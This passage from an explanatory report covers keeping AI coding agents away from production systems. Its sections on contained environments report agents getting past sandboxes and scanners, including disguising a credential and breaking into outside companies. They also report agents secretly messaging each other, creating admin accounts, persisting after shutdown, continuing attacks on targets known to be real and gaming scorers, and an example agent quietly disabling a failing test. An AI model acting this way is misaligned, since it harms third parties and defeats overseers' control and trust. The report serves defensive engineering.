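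Some evidence suggests that people would do this better. Users reject plans far more often than single commands. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without a close look. That could be because careful developers both inspect diffs and check risky commands. In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so the idea wouldn't meet much resistance.

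Fewer decisions are probably not enough, because even early in a session the testers caught only about 17%. The engineer also needs to see what the change would do, which a line such as `make migrate` doesn't show her. The findings of Yu and colleagues suggest that someone who reviews every migration for a year may become less thorough. They recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person.

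### Whether a good classifier makes separation unnecessary

A company could also draw the opposite conclusion from the tester study. If the classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and isn't affected by fatigue, the company could let the agent work on live systems instead of setting up a separate environment.

This is a reasonable choice for a hobby site with three visitors and a good backup, but it's a gamble for the web shop because some harmful commands still get past the classifier. On the assumptions above, the shop has a 3.3% chance of serious damage per night and about an even chance over a month.

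Anthropic doesn't recommend it either. In the announcement with the 89% figure, the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Careful review by someone who knows the system is different from clicking through prompts, so this advice doesn't contradict the study in which people did so badly. Anthropic drew the same distinction in March, when it called auto mode a large improvement for people who skip all prompts and "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully.

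Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

A classifier makes a bad deletion less likely but doesn't change what the deletion destroys.

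## What a dedicated development environment has to separate

A dedicated development environment is a disposable workspace made for an agent, with its own machine, data and credentials, from which the agent cannot change production. The case for using one in long sessions has five premises:

1. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for.
2. Written instructions make such actions rarer but don't reliably prevent them.
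3. People pay less attention to each action as a session gets longer.
4. Some damage to production is permanent.
5. Most development work doesn't need production.

The incidents, the controlled tests and the approval studies support the first four. Together, those four imply that it is risky to leave an agent alone with a live system. The fifth concerns what is lost by avoiding that risk. If most development work did need production, a separate workspace would prevent the agent from doing its job, and a company might reasonably accept the risk instead.

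### How much development work needs production

The best evidence comes from the payments company Stripe, whose *Minions* describes unattended agents that produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week. People review the changes but write none of the code. The agents work on "devboxes", rented cloud machines in Stripe's test environment, and have no access to real user data, production services or the open internet. A mistake affects only one devbox, so Stripe gives the agents full permissions there and turns off confirmation prompts.

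Stripe doesn't publish its total number of pull requests, and its engineers presumably give these agents suitable tasks, so the engineers' own practice is better evidence. Most human-written code at Stripe also comes from devboxes, which the company built for its engineers long before coding agents existed. But Stripe has over three million automated tests, and a company with few tests would learn less from a trial outside production.

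Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, is a less clear-cut case because its agent, Inspect, uses information from production. Inspect writes three of every four pull requests that Ramp merges, according to *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* by Linear, one of Ramp's suppliers. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, confirms that Inspect gets read-only keys to services that hold logs and company data. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* adds that Inspect can query a read-only copy of the production database, with sensitive details removed.

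According to the summary of a Ruby on Rails podcast, the customer-service software company Intercom goes further by letting Claude run queries on production through a console, and non-engineers use this most. Such a console can normally change data as well as read it, so its safety depends on the limits behind it.

The clearest counterexample is Spawn, a game whose developer says that agents change the live code directly and release it every hour. The developer, whom Willison quotes, says about 60% of the work starts from things like production errors and bug reports. But an agent in a separate workspace can read an error report and fix the fault there. The 60% is evidence that developers need to know what is happening in production, but not that they need to change it.

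Some work consists of changing production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto, a software company, who switches off auto mode when he uses Claude Code on live infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand.

The fifth premise therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. Most development work can be done without changing production, but much of it needs information from production. A company can supply that information through log extracts, error reports and read-only copies. The web shop's engineer could copy the error message for the failed discount code into the workspace and leave out the live password.

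### Compute

Compute means the machine that runs the agent's commands. There are three common ways to separate it.

A container is a group of programs that can access only their own files and any folders the user shares with them. It uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it is harder for a program to escape. A cloud workspace is a container or virtual machine on a provider's hardware.

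Willison thinks a local container is a reasonable risk for most people, even though programs have occasionally escaped from containers. He prefers GitHub Codespaces, which provides a container on a Microsoft machine. The worst he expects there is that an attacker steals the code or bad code gets into the attached repository.

An engineer can undo this separation with one setting. If she shares her home folder with the container so the agent can find its files, the agent can delete everything in that folder. Sharing the control socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, is worse because the agent can then start a second container with access to the whole disk.

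A workspace also has to start quickly, or people will go back to their own machines. Stripe keeps a pool of prepared devboxes so that an engineer can have one within ten seconds. Ramp rebuilds its workspaces every 30 minutes, according to *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026). A scheduled program copies the code, installs its dependencies and saves a snapshot of the disk. A new session starts from the latest snapshot and fetches only the changes made since.

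### Why a laptop is a poor choice

A developer's laptop holds much more than the project. Photoroom, a photo-editing company, lists cloud credentials, browser sessions, command history and connections to internal systems among the things an agent on a laptop might use. The company is moving its agents to remote containers, where they have full permissions but very little access to anything outside the container. One reason is that its developers benefit most from running ten to fifteen agents at once, which is too many for anyone to watch.

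In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyses historical prices of stock options, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The old test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the disk, in this case the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the originals too. The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was meant to delete only around 7,300.

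The developer also lost the project's local Git history, because Git keeps it in a hidden folder on the same disk. Git could still list the file names but no longer had the contents. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that Claude Code's undo function covers only edits made with the agent's own editing tools, not files deleted by a shell command.

This account rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are unconfirmed. It may not have been a production incident, since nobody else is known to have depended on the files. But the mechanism is believable, and the same thing would happen to a folder that customers did depend on. The developer had asked for separation but got a second folder on the same disk. Another machine with only a copy of the project would have had no originals for the junctions to point to.

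Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another loss on a personal machine, in August.

Laptops are also inconvenient for long sessions because they go to sleep when closed. Before Ramp moved its agents to the cloud, Sengottuvelu often carried his laptop around with the lid open.

### Credentials

A container that holds a production token is not separate from production. The container limits what the agent can do to the machine it runs on, but the agent can still send requests to a cloud provider over the network, and the provider checks only the token. If the PocketOS agent had run in a container that fully protected Crane's laptop, but with Crane's token in the project folder, it could still have sent the same `volumeDelete` request, and Railway would still have carried it out.

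The simplest remedy is to leave production credentials out of the development environment. In its guidance for Kiro, Amazon advises that an agent should never have access to a production account or deployment credentials unless someone has deliberately granted it. This advice fits the AWS outage of December 2025, which Amazon blamed on a role with broader permissions than expected.

If the task does need a credential, that credential should work only on test or staging systems. Even a narrow credential can leak, because any program in the workspace can read it. OpenAI therefore recommends a broker, a program outside the workspace that adds the credential to approved requests as they leave. The agent can then use the service without seeing the credential.

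In Claude Code's cloud version, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine, according to Anthropic. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, which has the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy first checks the request, for example that the agent is pushing only to the branch the user chose.

That check is essential because a broker that attached an administrator's key to every request would keep the key secret but still let the agent delete anything the key covers.

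### Data

There are three usual substitutes for live data:

- Seed data, such as the engineer's ten invented orders, is easy to rebuild but contains only the cases somebody thought of.
- Synthetic data comes from a program that invents records in bulk, perhaps 100,000 orders with a realistic spread of dates and prices. It can reveal a slow query, but it rarely contains the oddities of real data.
- Masked data is a copy of real records in which a program has replaced names, addresses and other personal details. It keeps the oddities, but also some of the risk. A delivery note such as "leave it with Mrs Olsen at number 14" still identifies someone after the program has replaced every name in the customer table.

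No substitute for production data will show every fault. Suppose the shop stored prices in whole cents until 2021 and still has a few thousand orders in that form. A new version of the software might fail only on those orders. An engineer can reduce this problem by adding an invented record to the seed data each time a fault appears in production. Testing on a nightly masked copy would reveal more such faults, but the shop would have to protect the copy almost as carefully as the original.

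Replit separated development databases from production ones within days of the SaaStr deletion, according to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*. Every published application built on Replit now has a development database and a production database. The agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the production one, which it reads through a continuously updated, read-only replica.

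The variable `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. The same code can therefore run in either place without edits, and the agent never has to work out which database it is using.

Even with the split, a bad change can still reach production later if the owner approves it. When the owner publishes, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made to the development one. It first flags changes that could remove data and lets the owner try the application on a copy of production with the changes applied.

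### Network access

Network limits help when another separation fails. If an agent finds a token that nobody knew about, it still needs a route to the system that accepts the token.

The strictest rule is to allow no connections, but an agent often has to download software libraries. The cloud version of Codex divides the session into two phases. In the first, a set-up script with full internet access installs what the project needs. In the second, the agent works with its internet connection off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A user who turns the connection on can restrict it to particular domains and HTTP methods. For example, the agent could be allowed to read a library's documentation but not to upload anything.

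OpenAI gives several reasons for this default. A web page might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to misbehave (prompt injection). The agent could also send private code or secrets to a stranger, or download harmful software.

A workspace in somebody else's cloud isn't necessarily separate from production. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes configurable levels of network access for Claude Code's cloud environments, and Cursor lets users and administrators restrict its cloud agents. Cursor also explains how to connect those agents to a company's internal network, and its *Secrets & Network* names two programs that do this without opening the internal services to the public internet. This is useful for reaching an internal test server, but if the live database is on the same network, the agent may be able to reach that as well.

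Rules based on domains can also be too coarse. A cloud provider may accept requests for staging and production at the same web address, so a rule that permits one permits both, and the engineer has to rely on the credential to keep them separate. Network limits have also been bypassed or found to have gaps, which is another reason not to depend on this separation alone.

### Cloud account and infrastructure state

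Agents that build or test infrastructure need to create and delete servers. They can do this safely in a cloud account of their own. If an agent misjudges how much a command will delete, the loss is limited to that account, which should contain only the agent's own work.

Teams that use Terraform should also keep a separate state file for each environment. But at DataTalks.Club, the agent unpacked an old state file over the current one, and it could have overwritten a separate file the same way. A separate account would have been safer because its credentials would have had no rights over the live platform, so a `destroy` command run with the wrong state file would have deleted nothing there.

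A separate account also makes it easier to limit spending, as Willison did with his $5 budget at Fly.io. An agent can waste money without breaking anything, as one did with the $375-a-month database in the study of GitHub issues. A $50 limit would have exposed that expense during the first month.

Most providers don't charge for extra accounts, only for what runs in them. The larger burden is administration, because someone has to set up each account and delete what nobody uses any more.

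### Backups

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent cannot delete the backup. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club seemed to lose their most recent backups along with their data, and both had to rely on copies that only the provider could find.

The web shop should therefore keep its nightly copy in a second cloud account. The live system should be able to add copies there but not change or delete them. A retention lock, which blocks deletion until a set date, also protects the copies from administrators' mistakes. Somebody should test restoring a copy to a spare server every few months, since GitLab learned only during its emergency that several of its backup methods did not work.

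This separation limits the loss from a harmful action to whatever happened since the last copy, whereas the other five prevent the action. Customers may still have to wait for the restore.

The agent's own work needs a backup too. Pushing each finished step to a remote Git repository takes almost no effort and would have saved much of what the developer on Reddit lost.

### Which separation would have stopped which incident

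The table covers four of the production incidents, one of the cases on Anthropic's research cluster, and the laptop case.

| Incident | Separation that would probably have stopped it | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credentials: no token in the workspace, or one for staging only | A container with the account-wide token inside |
| DataTalks.Club | Cloud account: a new account for the new website | A separate state file that the agent could overwrite |
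| AWS Cost Explorer | Credentials: a role that cannot delete a live environment | A separate machine with the engineer's role |
| SaaStr | Data: a development database | The declared code freeze |
| Research cluster, where a model ended other users' evaluations | Credentials: permission to end only the researcher's own jobs | A container connected to the cluster |
| Laptop, September 2026 | Compute: another machine with only a copy of the files | A test folder on the same disk |

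The right separation is easy to choose in hindsight. An agent blocked from one route might have found another, so a company that adopts only one separation from this table will still have gaps. Credentials appear most often, so they would be the first thing to fix.

The AWS case is the least certain. If the engineers asked Kiro to repair something in the live environment, as the newspaper's sources suggest, a narrower role might have blocked the repair as well as the deletion. An engineer would then have had to carry out the last step.

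### An overnight framework upgrade

Suppose the web shop's software uses an outdated framework, two major versions behind the current one. A framework is a ready-made base for web applications. Upgrading it means changing hundreds of lines, running the tests, and repeating this until they pass. Willison recommends this kind of task for agents if the project has good tests and the agent has the release notes. The engineer sets up the following workspace at ten in the evening. The figures are invented.

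| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Machine | A virtual machine in a cloud account used for nothing else |
| Code | A copy of the repository on the branch `upgrade-framework`, with the framework's release notes |
| Data | 5,000 synthetic orders and 40 seed records based on past faults |
| Outside services | Imitations of the payment company and the mail service |
| Network | The model's provider, a library of approved software packages and the Git proxy |
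| Credentials | One, which can push only to `upgrade-framework` |
| Left out | Live passwords, payment keys, customer records, deployment keys and permission to merge |
| Spending limit | $50 for the model and $10 for the machine |
| Checkpoints | A commit and a push after each group of tests passes, and a disk snapshot every 30 minutes |
| Expiry | The agent stops at six in the morning, and the machine disappears after three days |

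The provider and the cloud account enforce the spending limits, so the agent can't raise them. A timer outside the workspace stops the session and takes the snapshots. The engineer chooses a permission mode that doesn't prompt for approval, since she will be asleep.

At 1:40, the agent tests a migration that empties the orders table. It rebuilds the table from the sample data in two minutes and corrects the migration. At 3:15, the mock payment service rejects a request because the new framework signs it differently. The agent cannot check whether the real service would accept it, so it writes down the question and moves on. It finishes at 4:50.

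In the morning, the engineer finds a pull request with 22 commits and a bill for $38. Of the 1,143 tests, 1,139 pass and three fail, each with a note. The agent turned off the last one, a slow test of refunds, without being asked. She turns it back on, and it fails too. The workspace kept the night's mistakes away from customers, but it didn't make the code correct, so she still has to review it.

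She also has a migration that nobody has run on the live orders. If the machine had crashed at four, she would have lost at most half an hour of work. If the agent had reached the spending limit, she would have found a half-finished upgrade on the branch and could have decided whether to pay for the rest.

Nights like this are realistic. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five and left three pull requests. Nuro gives such agents research tasks with a clear score, so the agent can tell whether a change helped. Its engineers use auto mode and ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. This is good evidence that unattended night work is useful, but it isn't evidence about separation, because Vorwerck doesn't describe the machines or credentials.

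### Older rules for people

Separating development from production is an old rule. Three widely used security standards require it in some form, and all three requirements were written with human developers in mind.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-4(1) | US federal agencies and many contractors | Analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the operational one |
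| ISO/IEC 27001, control 8.31 | Companies that want a security certificate | Separate development, test and production environments, and secure them |
| PCI DSS, section 6.5 | Companies that handle payment cards | Separate pre-production from production and enforce this with access controls |

The NIST control is the narrowest of the three because it concerns the testing of changes. Its accompanying explanation is broader and calls for enough separation that test activity doesn't affect the operational system and operational information doesn't accidentally leak into the test environment. The card standard also keeps live card numbers out of pre-production systems unless the company protects those systems as strictly as production.

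These standards support separate environments, but they don't require one for each agent. A company could comply with all three while an engineer keeps an emergency password for the live database on her development laptop. That is tolerable if she uses the password only in emergencies. An agent running under her account could use it at any time, so the agent needs fewer permissions than she has. Photoroom reaches the same conclusion and argues that it holds even if a company can't clean up its developers' laptops.

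### Faults that appear only in production

The engineer's upgrade might pass every test and still fail on the day of release. For example, the new framework could store log-in cookies in a different format, which would log out every customer and empty their baskets. Tests in the workspace would miss this because it has no customers with old cookies. They would also miss problems caused by heavy traffic, such as two customers trying to buy the last lamp in the same tenth of a second.

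Better imitations reduce this drawback of separation, and agents have made them cheaper to build. Willison describes a team whose agents built a working clone of part of Slack, the messaging service, to test software against. Engineers could have built such a clone without agents, but nobody would have paid for it.

Some faults will remain whatever the team does, but an agent with access to production wouldn't necessarily find them either, except by causing them. Teams usually handle these faults by releasing a change to a few customers first and watching for errors. That precaution concerns how the work reaches production rather than where the agent writes it.

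### Upkeep, expense and small teams

A workspace needs constant maintenance to keep up with changes in production. About five people maintain Inspect at Ramp, according to Port, although its first version took only days or weeks to build. When an engineer at Ramp feels they need to work locally again, Sengottuvelu's team tries to add the missing tool or code to the workspace. Without that maintenance, people would probably start copying credentials into the workspace or stop using it.

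A company can pay a supplier to do much of the maintenance. Photoroom compared three options in April 2026 and found that Coder, which a company runs on its own servers, gave the most control but required the most work. Anthropic's managed service separated credentials from the rest of the environment well, but moving away from it later would be hard. OpenAI's was the most polished but had coarser permissions.

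Whether this is worth the money depends on what an accident would cost. Suppose serious damage to the web shop's live system would cost $20,000. At the invented risk of 3.3% used earlier for a night on a live system with a classifier, the expected loss is about $660 a night. The workspace in the example cost at most $10 for the machine, since the shop would pay for the model either way. If the risk per action were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would be about $7, and the machine alone would cost more than it saved. A small company might still prefer a regular bill of $10 to a slight chance of losing $20,000.

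For a hobby site with a good backup, an accident might cost $50, and full separation would be excessive. One Replit user complained, in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, that having two databases was annoying for an application that changed every day. Others suggested connecting the published application to the development database, which removes the annoyance but also restores the agent's ability to wipe the live data.

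A small team can separate its agents without first building a staging system, because the workspace doesn't have to be a faithful copy of production. For the web shop, a GitHub Codespace with a few invented orders would be enough for most tasks, and Willison notes that the free allowance is generous. The team should then check that the repository contains no live credentials and keep one backup where the agent can't reach it. This might take an afternoon, and it would guard against the mistakes that did the most damage at PocketOS and SaaStr.

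## Cases in which an isolated environment turned out to be connected

A dedicated environment protects production only if the two are not connected. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents had reached real systems from environments the companies believed were contained. Both employ security specialists and had good reasons to be careful, so a small web shop shouldn't assume its own workspace is isolated just because nobody has noticed a problem.

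### A research model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to ordinary development work. OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and one of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a public pull request.

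Earlier models had stopped trying at the same point, so the sandbox's weakness didn't matter until OpenAI put a more persistent model inside. A team that switches to a new model should test its workspace again, even if it has changed nothing else.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. The disclosure did little harm because the pull request contained only a training technique. If it had contained a customer list, closing it would not have undone the leak.

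In another task, a scanner blocked the model's request because it contained a credential. The model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.

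OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. That judgement seems slightly generous. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it could on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring limited access.

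### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In one case, AI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each worked in its own container with no direct internet access, but the containers could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran for its researchers. The service had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Many containers used the same credential to access the service, and agents could leave files there for other agents to find. The containers were therefore connected to one another and, through flaws in the service, to the internet.

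The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; an internal team sees some of this activity at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
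| 4–7 July | The service fails; OpenAI finds that it has been compromised, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

OpenAI made that connection nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the first internet access through the service. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster later that day. Hugging Face had already attributed the intrusion to an AI agent but didn't know whose model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

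People at OpenAI saw relevant activity in May and June, so a lack of alerts doesn't fully explain the delay. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. They had the package service repaired, and the tests started again.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partial outside check. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

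Impossible tasks were part of the cause. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from that research environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network control around them. Monitors read the models' written reasoning, and staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of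 this incident, so detecting it is an easy test.

### Anthropic's three affected organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents broke into the production systems of three organisations in six of these runs. The agents were meant to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network, in a test environment provided by Irregular, an outside firm.

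Anthropic told the agents in the prompt that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. No agent had to break through anything:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
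- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents within two days. The earliest dates from April, so Anthropic had missed at least one of them for about three months. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

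Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the agents were mistaken about where they were. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called them a failure of operational security and also named two alignment problems. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep going, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later description fits better because Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued each time.

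The company also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It paused its cyber tests and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. External testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and keep the keys for the model's API outside the environment.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) also lists Google and Meta among the companies that have reported agents going rogue, but it doesn't give enough detail to compare their environments with these.

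### What OpenAI found after its repairs

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During its 11-day pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it added that the agents found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were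 harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

### What applies to ordinary coding sessions

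The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review all happened during tests in which the agents' task was to attack computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They show that isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this rate can't be used to estimate how often an agent would escape during ordinary coding work, such as upgrading a web framework.

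In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions customers get could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

Still, some of the behaviour began during ordinary tasks rather than hacking exercises. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't download. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, the agent that left the first message was looking for a missing protein file. A coding agent could easily face the same problem if somebody forgets to copy a file the project needs into the workspace.

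In November 2026, Anthropic published a test called Siren that is closer to everyday use. Its agents do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent Claude models looked outside, tried to get out or got out in 21–32% of cases, though they rarely misused what they found. ETV Bharat reports that the rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the agents, so the 21–32% figure isn't an escape rate for normal work either. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra behaved much better once the limits were explicit.

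Anthropic now advises testers to tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent is told it has no access when it does, it has a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation and no instruction to leave them alone.

### Checks before a long run

The engineer can test the workspace before leaving an agent to upgrade the framework overnight. Most of the checks take a few minutes, and she can script them.

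| Check | How to test it | Laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | From inside the workspace, try the live shop, its database server and an unrelated website; all should fail | Anthropic's test machines had open internet access |
| Reachable credentials | Search files and environment variables, then look up what each credential permits | Many of OpenAI's containers used the same credential |
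| Shared storage | Save a file in one workspace and look for it from another | OpenAI's agents left messages in the package service |
| Alerts | Make a harmless forbidden request and time how long it takes to reach a person | OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert |
| Stopping the run | Start a dummy session with a background program, stop it from outside and see what is still running | OpenAI found another copy of a model running after it had reported the shutdown |

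The first check would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but OpenAI's containers would have passed it because they had no direct internet connection. So the engineer also has to list every service the workspace may contact and find out what each one can reach. Her overnight workspace uses a library of approved software packages, the kind of service that failed at OpenAI. If the agent can only download from it, and it contains only packages somebody has already approved, the library needs no open internet connection.

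Keeping a company's own keys out of the development environment, which PocketOS failed to do, isn't enough if the agent can get online. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally published. Network limits therefore protect other companies as well as the one running the agent, and they should cover email too. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing mail to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

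None of these checks can find a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got out through previously unknown vulnerabilities. The shop has to notice an escape through such a flaw and stop it.

Stopping an agent can be difficult. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible, but it found one more version on 29 July. Its responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. To stop its agent fully, the web shop would need to shut down the machine, revoke the agent's credential at the code-hosting service and check for anything the agent started elsewhere.

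The engineer will be asleep, so an alert on her phone may not be enough. The monitor should stop the run itself and leave the explanation for the morning. If the alarm were false, the shop would lose one night's work on the upgrade.

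## How agent work reaches production, and when agents act there directly

At the end of the overnight session, the framework upgrade is still on a branch. Four tests need repair, and nobody has run the migration on the live orders. Customers get the upgrade once it passes the shop's release gates, the checks between development and production. The agent needs no production credential for this because the release system has its own.

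### Six release gates

The first gate is the branch. The agent's credential can push only to `upgrade-framework`, so the shop keeps running the old version until somebody merges the pull request. This gate doesn't test the agent's changes.

Automated tests catch the faults somebody has thought of. The engineer repairs the four tests, and all 1,143 run again on a machine the agent can't change. They pass, but they can't rule out the problem with old login cookies.

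A colleague then reads the diff. He notices that the agent has replaced the shop's method of rounding sales tax with the framework's, which differs by a cent on some orders. Only someone who knows why the shop rounds as it does would see this as a mistake. The colleague is less likely to notice a problem outside the diff, such as a warehouse program that reads a column the upgrade no longer fills.

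The upgrade also needs one new server. Before Terraform changes anything, it can produce a plan listing what it would add, change or destroy. The engineer expects one addition, so she would stop if the plan also included a database. Grigorev got such a warning at DataTalks.Club, when Terraform's plan listed far too many resources. The plan doesn't show what data a server holds or who uses it. It can also go out of date, so the release system should carry out the exact plan she approved.

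The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. At the web shop's invented rate of 50 orders a minute, one order would fail every two minutes, compared with ten every minute if all traffic went to the new version.

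A canary would catch the cookie problem, but it might not show clearly which version caused it. A customer might get one page from the new version and the next from the old one. If the old version can't read the new cookie, it logs her out too, so both versions show errors. Google warns about this kind of interference. The shop can reduce it by keeping each customer on one version.

A canary also needs enough traffic. The shop's 5% comes to 2.5 orders a minute, so it takes 40 minutes to see 100 orders. Faults that appear only under heavy load won't show up at three in the morning however long the shop waits. Graphite, which sells code-review software, quotes AWS as saying it waits at least an hour after deploying to the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions.

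The last gate is automatic rollback, in which a program compares the two groups and returns everybody to the old version if the new one does clearly worse. A feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off, can be quicker because, as AWS notes, the team doesn't have to roll anything back. Both methods depend on what the shop measures. If it tracked only errors and orders, it could miss a bug that gave everyone a 100% discount, because the error rate would stay the same and orders would probably rise.

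According to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*, the navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. This is the company's own estimate, but it seems realistic because a canary release catches only problems that appear early and in the metrics being monitored.

### Why a data migration needs its own procedure

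A rollback replaces the program but leaves the data as it is. The two versions in a canary release usually share one database, so a migration meant for 5% of customers affects all of them.

The shop's `price` column shows how this can go wrong. Most orders store the price in dollars, such as 24.90, but the oldest store it in whole cents, such as 2490. The new framework expects cents everywhere, so the agent wrote a migration that converts the column in place. The migration took a second on 5,000 synthetic orders. In production, every running copy of the old program would start to read 2490 as $2,490, and rolling back the upgrade would only start more copies that misread the converted prices.

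A safer version spreads the change over several weeks:

| Step | What the team does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds an empty column, `price_cents`, which the old program ignores | Delete the empty column |
| 2 | Releases a program that writes both columns and still reads `price` | Roll back the program |
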